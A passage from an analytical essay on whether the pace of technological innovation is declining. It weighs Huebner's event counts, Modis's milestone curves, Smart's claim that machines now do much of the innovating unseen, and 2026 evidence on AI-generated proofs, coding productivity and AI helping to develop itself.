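How large the miss is also depends on what counts as one milestone. In 2020 Modis thought the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. In 2025 he grouped AI with big data and social media and moved nanotechnology and bioengineering to the following milestone. He had once doubted a suggestion to add Facebook, asking whether Thomas Edison would have found it as important as the Internet. He wrote that people remember recent events better than distant ones, which alone could make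 milestones seem to crowd towards the present. He now thinks people remember the greatest milestones despite this bias. This bias would exaggerate recent change, whereas a lack of hindsight among Huebner's chroniclers would hide it.

For the new fit he dropped everything before the domestication of fire and used 14 milestones. They came mainly from four lists, by Sagan, the biochemist Paul Boyer, Modis and a colleague, and ChatGPT, whose list he checked and edited. He says only the milestones from the Renaissance onward have much effect on the shape of the curve. The gaps between these are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. They shrink less steadily than they used to, which is his evidence that the acceleration is ending. But no gap is longer than the one before it, so the decline appears only in the extrapolation.

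The estimated peak has also moved. In 2002 Modis interpolated between milestones and put it at about 1990, while the same method applied to the new fit gives about 2015. The estimate thus moved forward 25 years in 23, as one would expect if the fit is biased towards a low ceiling and is repeated with later data. Modis considers the results largely compatible, because the Internet milestone now comes slightly before the peak instead of at it.

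His most recent paper, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), repeats one of the fits from his 2025 paper with the same constants. It puts the next milestone around 2050, perhaps a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. Modis expects this cluster to add less complexity than AI but more than nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor together. The 2025 paper puts later milestones around 2085 to 2092 and 2142 to 2163. A milestone in 2050 would not yet show a slowdown, because the predicted gap after AI, 27 to 29 years, is about the same as the gap before it. A much earlier milestone would count against the forecast, but the first clearly longer gap would not end until the 2080s or 2090s.

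In these last two papers Modis also returned to population, which had played a different role in 2005. He fitted a logistic curve to world population and found that its annual increase peaked in 1997, 23 to 25 years before the peak in complexity. That is roughly how long a newborn takes to grow up and start contributing. If population growth does drive complexity, the slowdown he expects would come from fewer people being added each year, and worthwhile inventions need not be running out. Modis says the match does not prove causation. It is weak evidence even as a correlation, because any two curves with a single peak will line up once one is shifted by the right number of years.

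## Smart's case that machines now do the innovating

In 2005, Smart accepted that people might be innovating less, but he thought machines were innovating more, in places where nobody counts it. *Measuring Innovation in an Accelerating World*, his review of Huebner's paper, examines the reasons behind an "apparent decline" in global innovation, according to the Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Articles and Books*. If innovation depends on how many people are born, as Modis's later papers suggest, a slowdown matters less once machines do part of the inventing.

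### Saturated needs

One potential explanation for the human slowdown, according to the MetaFilter post that linked to the review, is that innovation started by people levels off as incomes rise, just as energy consumption and population growth do. Once technology satisfies most of their current needs, people may care less about developing more of it and turn to personal growth. Smart linked this to psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs, which runs from food and shelter up to esteem and self-fulfilment.

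Nicholas Carr later made a similar argument, without relying on machines, in Rough Type's *The hierarchy of innovation*. He proposed that people are as creative as ever but now work in areas that produce smaller and less visible breakthroughs. In *Why has innovation slowed down?*, Berkun objects to basing the argument on Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which he considers largely made up from observations of American culture. He also points out that people pursue several levels of need at once. One MetaFilter reader thought people would keep inventing new needs.

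The dates are a bigger problem for this explanation. Huebner's rate peaked in 1873, when nobody yet had a car or electric light at home, so satisfied needs cannot have started the decline. If satisfied needs slowed innovation later, the effect should be clearest in the richest countries. The German and French declines after the Second World War fit this, but Buera and colleagues found a long rise in the United States.

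Smart had another reason to expect human change to slow. In the Acceleration Studies Foundation's 2005 newsletter *Strategic Insights in Accelerating Technological Change*, he commented on a 2003 article by Tessaleno Devezas and George Modelski, who had modelled the development of world social organisation as a logistic curve. By Smart's account, this development was fastest around the year 1000 and was now about 80 percent complete. He thought they made a good case, and his "bet" was that increasingly autonomous technology would take over from human societies as the leading edge of change.

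Smart's argument rests on what he called a "cascade of S curves", in which a new system starts before the old one has levelled off, so overall progress keeps accelerating. In computing, transistors replaced vacuum tubes in this way, and integrated circuits then replaced separate transistors. These past successions are some reason to expect another, but they don't show that machines have already taken over innovation from people.

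### Innovation under the hood

Smart's example for Adler was the computation behind a modern car's design, supply chain and automated production. Software can simulate many versions of a part and reject the weaker ones, or work out a cheaper delivery schedule. The car improves, but no single step would be listed in a history of technology. Smart said these computations had become "so incremental and abstract that we no longer see them as innovations". He expected people to settle into "a comfortable cocoon" and leave work and innovation to machines.

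Smart's case combines two claims, that much innovation is now invisible and that machines produce it. An example from production planning supports only the first. The mathematician Martin Grötschel estimated that a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Computers had become roughly 1,000 times faster, and the methods of calculation roughly 43,000 times faster. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology published the estimate in *Designing a Digital Future* (2010). Few people outside the field would have noticed this improvement, but mathematicians and programmers, not machines, devised the better methods.

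Smart's account also requires a great deal of unrecorded innovation. Just to keep the rate in 2004 at its 1873 level, this innovation would have had to equal about 69 important events that year, twice the 34 on Huebner's fitted curve, and acceleration would require more. Computers cannot explain why the curve turned down in the 1870s, though most of the later decline came after 1950, when they were spreading.

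### Measuring capabilities instead of events

Smart told Adler that "we're not measuring" machine innovation "very well". His recount of patents does not solve this problem, because a patent covers a specific invention that someone chose to protect, and most of the computation behind a car is never patented. He proposed no measure of his own in the interview.

Drexler suggested tracking capabilities such as transport speed and the cost of computation. These measures would capture the hidden progress Smart described, because they record what technology can do, whether people or machines improved it. According to Bailey, Kurzweil cited similar evidence in the growth of the Internet and the falling costs of DNA sequencing and computing, and predicted that by 2050 $1,000 would buy computing power comparable to that of all human brains.

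Smart (2026) now gives a number of this kind in an essay for the study *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*. He cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the cost of machine thinking fell 40- to 100-fold a year over the previous five years. If the rate held steady throughout, the total fall was about 100 million-fold at the lower rate and 10 billion-fold at the higher. Even the lower total is far beyond anything in Huebner's data, but it doesn't measure how much innovation the machine thinking produced.

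A capability can grow exponentially while countable inventions become rarer, because the growth depends on the size of the improvements as well as their number. If n improvements each multiply a capability by m, together they multiply it by mⁿ. Suppose the capability doubles every decade:

| Improvements in the decade | Gain from each | Total gain | Likely entries in a history |
|---|---|---|---|
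| 10 | 7.2% | 2-fold | 10 |
| 1 | 100% | 2-fold | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 2-fold | 0 |

The three decades are the same by Drexler's measure, but by Huebner's, innovation falls and then disappears. The last row shows Smart's case, in which the improvements are too small for anyone to record. Computer chips come close to this case. At the rate Adler gives for Moore's law, one doubling every 18 months, chip density grows about a million-fold in 30 years. A historian may list the transistor, the integrated circuit and the microprocessor, but is unlikely to add an entry for each of the 20 doublings.

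However, exponential growth does not show that progress is as easy as before. Bloom and colleagues, who found falling research productivity in the United States, also calculated that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density kept growing at the same pace because companies put far more effort into it. Moore's law is therefore compatible with Huebner's claim that people find it harder to develop new technology.

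Drexler's approach also has the problem of selection. Airliners cruise no faster now than in the 1960s, so transport speed suggests a limit, while the cost of computation suggests the opposite. Combining the two into one measure of innovation requires deciding how much each matters, which is as subjective as deciding which events are important. The exponential trends may not last. The innovation theorist Ilkka Tuomi told Adler that exponential growth "usually ends when it starts to matter". ITIF's *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?* (2013) dismissed the idea that the overall pace of innovation is accelerating exponentially as "utter nonsense".

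Smart has since discussed fields where progress is slowing. In an interview on the podcast Think Forward, he contrasted Moore's law with Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards), which describes the rising cost of developing a new drug, with companies spending "more and more dollars to get the same output". This complicates his 2005 argument, because drug companies also gained access to much cheaper computing, yet new drugs did not become cheaper to develop. Clinical trials and regulation may explain why, but if so, cheaper computing speeds up innovation only where nothing else holds it back.

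Drexler expected nanotechnology to break through Huebner's limit by letting people manufacture objects atom by atom on a desktop. He saw no physical or economic obstacle, though he said it would take many years of research. Such machines are still not available. He gave no date, so this doesn't refute him, but so far the example hasn't weakened Huebner's case either.

### Does it matter whether anyone notices?

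Huebner told Adler that it makes no difference whether people or machines produce an innovation. If the chroniclers of technology do not notice it, he said, "it is probably a minor event".

The first part of this answer is consistent with Huebner's count, which includes events regardless of who or what caused them. It fits less well with his suggestion that the human brain may limit innovation, since machines might then continue where people cannot.

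The second part depends on chroniclers noticing what matters, and the 37 entries for the space shuttle, many of them arguably minor, cast doubt on this. A shuttle launch has a date and an audience, which an improvement in planning software usually lacks, so chroniclers may well miss such improvements even when they are important.

Huebner's answer also judges each innovation separately. Each of the thousand small improvements in the table is minor, as he says, but together they double a capability. Grötschel's estimate shows that unnoticed progress can be very large over just 15 years. Huebner would need to argue that these accumulated gains have little economic value, which his remark to Adler does not do.

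Smart's argument has a different problem, because it is hard to say what evidence would weaken it. His account predicts that the count of events will fall as innovation moves into machines, so a falling count would not be evidence against it. If the count rose instead, he could say that some of the machines' work had become visible.

A fairer test would look at the effects of innovation. Hidden innovation in car design should still make cars safer, cheaper, more economical or quicker to develop. If manufacturers used a thousand times more computation but cars improved no faster than before, that would mean each improvement took more computation, not that innovation was accelerating. Productivity offers a similar test for the whole economy, and there the evidence is mostly against Smart, since productivity growth did not speed up as patents multiplied, a puzzle Kalyani set out to explain.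 Official statistics do miss some improvements in quality and many free services. But if Smart's hidden innovation need not show up in prices, quality or output, no observation could show whether it had happened.

### AI in 2026

AI has since produced innovations that are easy to notice. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to two problems in optimisation. Sophie Huiberts calls them the field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). One solution is an efficient algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. Linear programming is used to make many production and delivery plans, including the one in Grötschel's estimate. The other solution disproves a conjecture about paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes.

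These results give Smart's claim that machines can innovate much more direct support than his car example did. They do not support his claim that such work goes unseen. Researchers noticed the results at once because people had posed the problems and spent decades on them. If a machine solved a problem nobody had posed, the solution might go unnoticed, so hidden machine innovation could still exist.

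Under Huebner's method, the proofs are events like any others, and enough of them would reverse the decline. With the 2024 population of 8.1 billion, matching the 1873 rate would take about 130 important events a year, while his fitted curve gives 23. AI would have to add more than 100 a year, and a historian would have to judge them as important as the events in Bunch and Hellemans's book. The proofs are weaker evidence against his economic limit than against his event count, because the limit concerns technology worth developing and a disproved conjecture may never have a commercial use. The linear programming algorithm is more likely to have one, though an algorithm with a better theoretical guarantee isn't always faster in practice.

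Software development provides evidence closer to Smart's original example, because much of the work is hidden from users. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the highest figure, each unit of coding led to less than half as many releases as before.

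This makes activity inside the machine look like a poor measure of innovation. It also gives Huebner's remark some support, since users responded little to much of the additional code. Smart could reply that the code improved existing programs without producing new releases, but better programs should eventually attract users, and the downloads show no sign of this yet. Still, 30 percent more releases is a substantial gain, so the study is weaker evidence against the view that AI speeds innovation up than against equating computation with innovation.

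### Smart's dates

In the January 2005 newsletter, Smart wrote that the best estimates he had collected put the point at which autonomous technology surpasses humans 20 to 140 years away, with a rough average of 2060. Adler's article that July gave Smart's range for the singularity as 2040 to 2080, which is also centred on 2060 but only a third as wide. The article described the singularity as the point where change becomes so fast that people cannot predict where it will lead.

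By 2026 Smart thought an important part of this had arrived. He wrote that humanity had crossed the threshold of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, and that people were no longer the smartest or fastest-improving entities on Earth. His evidence was OpenAI's statement in February that a version of its model GPT-5.3-Codex had debugged its own training and contributed to its own design. That is 14 years before the start of his 2040 to 2080 window, but within the wider range he had given in the newsletter.

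A model that helps develop itself does not necessarily speed up development. Decrypt (October 2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International (November 2026) in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The two statements are hard to reconcile and leave the size of the effect uncertain.

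In his essay, Smart still treats computation much as he did in 2005. He calls AI computing capacity the "gross volume of thinking" and cites Epoch AI's estimate that the decentralised part, run by individuals and small organisations, is growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for large companies and states. He also cites its projection that locally controlled AI will overtake centralised AI by 2031. Smart expects the decentralised systems to be far beyond the power of any group of technology companies by 2036. He is still making predictions ten years ahead, so he does not think the singularity, as defined in Adler's article, has happened.
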